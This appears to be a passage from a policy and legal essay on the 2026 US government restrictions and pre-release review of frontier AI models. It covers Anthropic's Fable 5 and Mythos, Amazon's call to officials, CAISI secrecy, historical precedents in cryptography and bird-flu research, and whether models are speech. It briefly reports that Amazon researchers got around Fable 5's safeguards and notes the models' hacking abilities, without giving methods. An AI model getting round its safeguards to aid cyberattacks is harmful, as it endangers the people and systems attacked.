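Large developers took part in the AI framework from the beginning. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director held two meetings about advanced models in late April 2026, one with technology and security companies and one with trade groups. In August, Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described large technology companies pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts while lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" approach.

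Consultation is normal, and officials could not write a workable testing procedure without talking to the companies that run the models. Consultation is harder to justify when smaller rivals can't read the resulting procedure. The Brennan Center adds that some developers had made large donations to Trump or to projects connected with him while lobbying for exemptions from regulation. It is not known whether the developers got anything in return.

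Elon Musk had an open conflict of interest in his dealings with the testing office. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported that his company xAI signed an agreement to work with the office, then still called the US AI Safety Institute, while his cost-cutting team, DOGE, was threatening it with cuts. The office escaped the cuts, partly because members of Congress objected and industry supported it. There is no evidence that xAI got easier treatment, but the staff testing its models would have known that Musk might abolish their jobs.

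In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic, too, of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it exaggerated dangers to get rules that would burden its competitors. The rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would apply only to very large developers, itself included, so they would do little to burden start-ups. They could still benefit a company that already had a large safety staff.

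### Amazon's telephone call

The most suspicious-looking event of June was Amazon's approach to the government the day before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. Two sources told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, already had a call with White House officials scheduled for June 11 on another subject. He mentioned that his researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards, and the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's. A separate source confirmed to Reuters that Jassy had raised concerns, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).

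Amazon makes its own AI models, so it had something to gain from a competitor's trouble. But it had more to lose, because it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It had also told Anthropic about the problem first. The simplest reading is that Amazon reported a flaw and the government reacted more strongly than Amazon expected. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) also reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, called senior officials. If any of them competed with Anthropic and had no stake in it, their motives would deserve more attention than Amazon's.

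Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, denied at a House hearing in July that a company had prompted the action. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He attributed the action to the government's own evaluation of the risks and said CAISI was responsible for such assessments. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had called. Both accounts could be true if the call led officials to examine the risks and the evaluation led them to act. But officials would then have had less than a day for the evaluation, unless CAISI had already done most of it. CAISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and a source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times without hearing an objection.

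### Exemptions and early access

Observers disagreed about whether the exemption for open-weight models would help or hurt their developers, so it does not clearly favour any one company that took part in the framework. Nvidia, which attended the August meeting, could gain from the exemption because it publishes open-weight models and sells chips to others who run them.

The choice of trusted partners leaves more room for favouritism. A bank with early access can repair its systems weeks before a rival knows what to fix, and a security firm with access can sell repairs to everyone else. Amazon and Microsoft were among the first partners for Mythos, and both also sell cloud computing and develop competing models. Anthropic at first chose the partners in consultation with officials, an arrangement that could let a developer reward its best customers.

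In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cited a source who expected the White House to use Gold Eagle to approve which companies could get new models. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that decisions about their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Depending on which account is right, either officials can favour their friends or developers can still favour their customers, and in both cases an excluded company has no published test to cite.

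### Political leaders

The best-documented American case of political interference in a pre-publication review is that of John Bolton's memoir, which fell outside the three older regimes. Bolton, a former national security adviser to President Trump, submitted the memoir, which was critical of Trump, to the National Security Council. Ellen Knight, the career official who led the review, worked on it for four months and concluded in April 2020 that the revised manuscript contained no classified information. The White House then had a political appointee review it again, and he concluded that it contained a great deal of classified information. Knight's lawyer later told a court that officials had pressed Knight to help justify a lawsuit against Bolton.

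The administration denied any political motive. A federal judge refused to block the book because copies were already in shops, but after reading the disputed passages he thought Bolton had probably disclosed secrets. The case shows how hard it is to prove a motive, even when the reviewer testifies. Knight's account shows that political staff overrode the normal procedure, but not that they were wrong about every passage.

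The strongest evidence of hostility toward Anthropic is the "supply chain risk" label that came out of its contract dispute with the Defense Department. Some defence officials maintained that the company could not be trusted to be available when the armed forces needed it. The Brennan Center reports that a federal judge found the label to be an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. TechSpot reports that an appeals court in Washington let the Pentagon's blacklist stand in April, and that by May the Pentagon had signed deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

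That history does not prove that the June letter was a punishment. The department that quarrelled with Anthropic did not sign the letter, and allies of the administration denied any connection. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach Mythos's level, and another source said that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by taking the problem seriously and pausing access. Two weeks later officials asked OpenAI, which the administration viewed more favourably, to limit GPT-5.6. That request fits a policy based on models' capabilities. But the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models and no details of the threat. Anthropic showed Amazon's findings to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with them.

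Officials also had personal reasons to act. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been losing influence until the letter restored it, and that Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were fighting over who should lead. An official who wants to control a policy may prefer a dramatic decision to a careful one, whatever he thinks of the company.

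### What officials have kept back

On September 3, Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations* that the Protect Democracy Project had sued to obtain the framework, amid allegations that secrecy could hide corruption. The 132 pages the group received later that month were almost entirely blank. Marcus could learn little from them except that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been involved. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer, called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". But an honest security programme would also be expected to black out pages, so the redactions are not themselves evidence of corruption.

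Officials would hide the benchmark to keep test questions from developers, but that reason does not explain hiding the rules for choosing partners, the time limits or the definition of a covered model. VandeHei could not find out why the administration keeps its scrutiny of models secret.

Cairncross was one of the officials who told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The article summarises a June 9, 2026 report by Amrith Ramkumar in *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited unnamed sources. The instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help people with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman did not address the pause and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

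On June 26, Senator Budd's office asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing as much as possible. Budd did not oppose secret work, since he supported a large role for the NSA. He pointed out that CAISI had used its reports to warn Americans about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

The halt was not complete, since CAISI and UK AISI jointly published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. But by November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, ABC News reported. A government that publishes the faults of foreign models but not those of American ones could be protecting secrets that American developers shared in confidence, or it could be protecting the companies' sales. Some people defended CAISI's closer ties to the White House, arguing that they might bring it more money and influence.

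### Safeguards in the four regimes

The older regimes had several protections against misuse, but no regime had all of them. The table combines the voluntary review of cryptography papers with the licences and secrecy orders of the same period.

| Safeguard | Cryptography | Deemed exports | Biology | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Yes for exports, but not for the NSA's advice | Yes, by item and country | Yes, from 2012 | No |
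| Written reasons | For papers, as far as secrecy allowed | Yes, when Commerce refuses a licence | Yes, for the H5N1 papers | None required by the order |
| Appeal | For papers, to a committee of five | Yes, within Commerce | No, but the board reconsidered revised papers | None in the order |
| Reviewer separate from user or funder | No | Mostly | Partly | Not where the NSA decides |
| Expiry date | One year for secrecy orders, renewable | None for the rule | None for the 2014 pause | 30 days for government access, none for the partner stage |

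On paper, deemed-export licensing is the best protected against capture, because Commerce must tell an applicant why it intends to refuse a licence and allow time to reply. Yet the government bypassed that procedure when it used the same body of law against Anthropic. Kessler told the House committee that "is informed" letters do not need the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that no such interdepartmental review took place. He also said that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the June order.

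Formal safeguards do not guarantee much by themselves. NIST published Dual_EC in full and invited comments, but experts could not persuade it to act until there was an outside leak. Separating the reviewer from agencies with an interest in eavesdropping would have helped more, since a reviewer without that interest would have had no reason to defend the method after 2007. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be to let the NSA advise on threats while CAISI or another body decided which models were covered.

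### Records that could settle the charges

Commerce could answer much of the suspicion about June by publishing its letter and the evaluation Kessler described, with dangerous details removed and the date left in. An evaluation that began before Jassy's call would support Kessler, while one written after the letter would suggest that officials looked for reasons after deciding. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* proposed that Commerce also explain what a developer must do to remove the threat and whether other models might have the same weakness. Outsiders could then check whether Commerce treated Anthropic's competitors the same way.

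A log of the companies that contacted officials about a rival's model would show who the other five callers were. The government or the developers could publish the criteria for trusted partners, the organisations accepted and the number refused, leaving out the few names that would help an attacker work out where to look. If most partners ran hospitals, banks or power grids, the charge of favouritism would be much weaker.

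The NSA could report each year how many flaws it found while testing companies' models, how many it passed to the people who could repair them, and how long that took. The report would not have to name any flaw. An inspector general with the right clearances could check the figures against the agency's files, including those on any model that officials had rejected.

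## Is review by request lawful and voluntary?

From the 1980s to 2012, authors and editors who received requests for review could mostly ignore them without punishment. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 in June 2026 was voluntary only in the sense that no law required it. It is still unclear whether the government could lawfully have ordered what it asked for, because the customer that sued over the June letter to Anthropic dropped its case once the models were available again.

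### A test of voluntariness

A request is voluntary if the recipient can refuse without being worse off. That depends on whether an author or developer may lawfully refuse, what happens to those who do, and whether the state has a penalty it could use, since even an unused penalty can pressure people to comply.

| Request | Lawful to refuse? | What happened to those who refused | Penalty in reserve |
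|---|---|---|---|
| NSA review of cryptography papers, from 1981 | Yes | No known punishment | Arms-export law, lost grants, a threatened statute |
| Journal editors' own statement, 2003 | Yes | No known punishment | A possible statute |
| Advice to cut the H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Yes, for the journals | Nobody refused before the board changed its advice | Lost grants for the authors, little for the journals |
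| Request to limit GPT-5.6, 2026 | Yes | OpenAI complied | An export-control letter, lost federal contracts |

The cryptography scheme was nearly voluntary. The most serious penalty the government held in reserve was under the arms-export law, which J. A. Meyer had cited in his 1977 warning letter. But in 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using that law to stop private scientists from publishing ideas about ciphers would be unconstitutional, which helps explain why the NSA asked rather than ordered. Researchers with federal grants were less free, as Leonard Adleman found.

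Journal editors wrote their own promise in 2003, partly to head off a law. In 2012 *Science* and *Nature* could have printed the H5N1 papers at once, since the biosecurity board only gave advice and neither journal depended on federal grants. The scientists who wrote the papers did depend on those grants, so the board's request was much less voluntary for them than for the editors.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its own case voluntary and contrasted it with Anthropic's. According to Axios, Altman had told employees that a limited launch was "not our preferred long term model". Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, recounts that the White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests and talks with the company's executives. From the outside, this process is hard to distinguish from applying for a permit.

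No developer is publicly known to have refused such a request, so the nearest evidence comes from Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms. Two courts have since disagreed about the "supply chain risk" label that followed. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California found the label to be "unlawful retaliation" against a company whose products posed no meaningful threat to national security. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that a divided appeals court in Washington sided with the Pentagon in a separate case in September. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, which was still pending in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). Even the favourable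 ruling came six months after the label. If Dean Ball is right that developers earn back much of a model's cost in the few months after release, a company could win in court and still lose most of that revenue.

The government has also kept its penalty available. When Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, he reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane represented the customer that sued, but it quotes Lutnick's letter directly. According to S&P Global, Representative Ami Bera asked at the July hearing whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, and Kessler replied with his remark about the bureau's "tools".

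OpenAI could therefore lawfully refuse, but it had good reason to fear the consequences. Even so, it may have agreed because it shared the officials' concern or thought their goodwill was worth a two-week delay.

American courts apply a similar test. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent distributors lists of books it considered unfit for young people, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. The commission could not ban the books, but the Supreme Court held that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court unanimously repeated that officials may persuade a company but may not coerce it in order to suppress speech. Judges consider what the official said, what power the official had, and whether the company took the words as a threat. The White House offices that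 approached OpenAI do not issue licences, and nobody has reported that they threatened the company, so a coercion claim would be hard to win on the public record. It would also fail if releasing a model is not speech.

### What a licence for speech must include

When officials stop speech in advance, courts presume that the restraint is unconstitutional, and the officials have to justify it. In most other lawsuits against the government, the challenger has to show that officials broke the law.

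*Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) set out what a lawful screening scheme needs. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but convicted him anyway. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, because an exhibitor who was turned down had to go to court himself and might wait months for an answer. It required these safeguards:

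- The censor must prove that the speech is unprotected.
- Within a short, fixed time, the censor must grant the licence or go to court.
- Any restraint before the judge rules must only preserve the existing position, for the shortest time practicable.
- The court must decide promptly.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the court let a city require permits for large events in its parks without these safeguards, because the rule applied to every large gathering whatever its message. A rule aimed at particular subjects or opinions must usually pass "strict scrutiny", meaning it must serve a compelling purpose and restrict little more speech than necessary. Rules that apply regardless of message face an easier test, so both sides in the disputes over encryption argued about whether officials objected to what a program expressed or to what it did.

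### Three cases about source code

In 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*. The department said yes, but when he asked about a disk containing source code printed in the book, it ruled that the disk was a munition. Karn sued, and in 1996 a federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but dismissed the case, reasoning that the government was regulating the disk because it could encrypt messages, not because of any idea on it. An appeals court sent the case back after the Commerce Department took over most encryption licensing.

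Daniel Bernstein's challenge was more successful, for a time. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he devised Snuffle, a way to make a cipher from a hash function, which condenses data into a short fingerprint. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it. Bernstein argued that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. In May 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed by two votes to one, and held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint without the *Freedman* safeguards. Officials had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline, and an applicant who lost could not get meaningful review in court.

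That September, the same court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not a precedent even in California. The government loosened the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to the lower court. A judge dismissed it in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against the kind of work Bernstein did.

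Peter Junger, an Ohio law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the printed textbook chapter containing such code but would need a licence to export the electronic version. In April 2000 another federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do, and sent the case back because the rules had changed. The court did not decide whether the old licensing rules were lawful, and its ruling is binding in only four states.

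The government relaxed the controls before any higher court had to choose, so its legal power was never finally settled. It had good reasons to relax them, as the history of the 40-bit limit shows. Later decisions suggest that calling code "speech" would not have settled the matter. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but still upheld an order against posting it.

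### The Dutch ruling on the bird flu paper

A Dutch court ruled on whether a biology paper needed an export licence. In 2012 the Dutch government told Ron Fouchier that he needed one to send his H5N1 manuscript to *Science*, because European rules controlled technology for producing certain viruses. He applied under protest and got the licence in April, but his employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement. Erasmus thought the paper fell under the rules' exemptions for basic scientific research and information already in the public domain.

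In September 2013 a court in Haarlem disagreed, holding that the work was not basic research because it had a practical aim, to make the virus spread through the air. The paper also went beyond what other scientists had published. An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling on procedural grounds in July 2015, without deciding whether such papers need a licence.

The American exclusion for fundamental research depends mainly on whether the scientists are free to publish, so it would probably have covered Fouchier's results. The European exemption depends on why they did the experiment, which is harder to judge because a virologist who studies how flu spreads usually hopes the answer will be useful.

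### The legal basis of the June letter

Lutnick relied on two powers when he restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

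Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown thought the fear had some basis in fact, given the models' reported capabilities. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it odd to apply a rule about a defined set of countries to every foreigner, and noted that the letter did not specify which military uses the models enabled. Commerce could answer that a ban limited to Russia would be easy to evade, because a Russian agency can open an account through Canada.

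Section 4817 raises a procedural problem. Members of Congress asked Lutnick whether Commerce had gone through interagency consultation and public notice, which they understood the section to require, before it treated the models as an emerging technology. Kessler said at the July hearing that "is informed" letters need no interagency review. That may be a good answer under section 744.22(b), but it doesn't show that Commerce met the separate requirements of section 4817.

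The larger objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. In published opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. A customer in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer without receiving the model's weights. Mayer Brown reports that companies widely rely on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the department's website in June.

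The same reasoning applies to foreigners inside the United States, since Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a "release" under the deemed-export rule. But an Anthropic engineer who works directly with the weights probably does receive controlled technology, if the weights are controlled, so the letter had a stronger legal basis for some of Anthropic's foreign employees than for its customers.

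Commerce's best reply is that selling a model's answers gives away part of the model, if enough answers can reproduce much of its ability. A rival can attempt this through distillation, sending the model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of distillation. But *Harvard Law Review* compares the answers to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

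Another possibility, raised by law professor Alan Rozenshtein, is that some answers are themselves controlled technology. If a model explained how to make a missile part, the explanation might need a licence no matter who wrote it. This theory avoids the question of remote access, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it would justify controls only on particular answers, and Lutnick restricted the models as a whole.

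Congress could settle the point by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which was pending when Mayer Brown wrote at the end of June and would let Commerce regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that Commerce lacked that power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes propose a law merely to remove doubt. Even if the bill passed, Commerce would have to show that the model was an item it could control.

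### The lawsuit that ended early

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It was building Fable 5 into its products and employed developers in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the directive exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion said Anthropic had acted only "under threat of enforcement consequences", according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It wanted the judge to cancel the directive and signalled that it would also seek an order to stop officials from enforcing it, The Next Web (2026) reported.

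Fable 5 became available again eight days after Legion filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion then dropped the suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the case did not change the law.

Legion might have been able to continue its case. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if it ended too quickly to be litigated and is likely to happen again to the same party. Nineteen days is short, and Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have helped Legion argue that it was still at risk. But a small company whose software works again has little reason to pay to make that argument.

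### Whether models are speech

If a model is not speech, the *Freedman* safeguards do not apply to a licence for it. Lawyers disagree about whether a model is speech, partly because some mean the weights, others the code that produces them, and others the output that users read.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, agree about weights but think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model. Mark and Scher work for organisations concerned about dangerous AI, and they favour requiring government approval for models. The argument about weights is strongest for a file of billions of numbers that nobody reads.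 It is weaker when researchers publish weights for others to study, which looks more like what Bernstein did.

On the other side, an essay in the legal publication Lawfare calls language models "models of expressive activity" and argues that they have a clear claim to being pure speech themselves. Restrictions would then face strict scrutiny. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies on the public's right to receive information and developers' right to editorial control. The Supreme Court recognised a right to receive information in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. Under this theory, the Americans who lost access to Fable 5 in June could claim a violation of their own rights, whatever rights Anthropic had.

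Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's opinion about the best Beatle can be one that its user and everyone at its developer would reject. Such an answer is hard to describe as one person's message to another. The essay does not conclude that every AI law is constitutional. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a similar middle position at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026). She thought some of what developers do is expressive and officials might try to control which viewpoints people see, but not everything about a chatbot is speech.

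The purpose of a restriction may matter more than its label. A rule against models that can break into a power company's network concerns what a model does, and courts have often upheld such rules for software. A rule against models that criticise the president would be censorship. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons falls between the two, because the danger may lie in a written answer. Mark and Scher think such a test might have to pass strict scrutiny, and that it could do so.

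Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections without waiting for courts to settle the question. Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to assume strong First Amendment protection, since a court could otherwise strike down the system after it had started operating.

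If such a licence followed the *Freedman* rules, officials would have a fixed number of days to approve a model or go to court, where they would have to prove the danger. The June letter met almost none of these requirements. It took effect within hours, had no expiry date and left Anthropic to persuade the officials who had issued it. The FRONTIER Act would come closer to meeting them, but its provisional orders could still last 45 days, generally without a judge's review.

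The safeguards make it harder for the government to stop a release, especially of an open-weight model. If officials miss their deadline, they can still ask a judge to suspend a hosted model after release, but people will already have copies of an open-weight model by the time the judge rules. Congress could allow a longer review for open weights, or a short automatic delay while a court considers the case. Either would restrain the academics and small developers who have the strongest claim that releasing a model is speech.

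### What a court or Congress would have to decide

A judge who gets another case like Legion's would first have to decide whether to hear it, since Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. A company can still claim that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. The judge would then have to decide whether a model's answer is a "release" of the model and whether Commerce could skip the steps in section 4817. Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds. If the judge ruled that remote use is not an export, the company would win without the court deciding whether models are speech.

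Congress can act without waiting for that case. It would have to decide whether Commerce may control remote use, which abilities justify a restriction, and how soon officials must defend a restriction in court. It would also have to choose between making review compulsory and protecting developers who decline it, for example by forbidding agencies to count a refusal against a company when they award contracts or impose export controls. A company that suspected retaliation would still have to prove why officials had acted, and the officials would hold most of the evidence.
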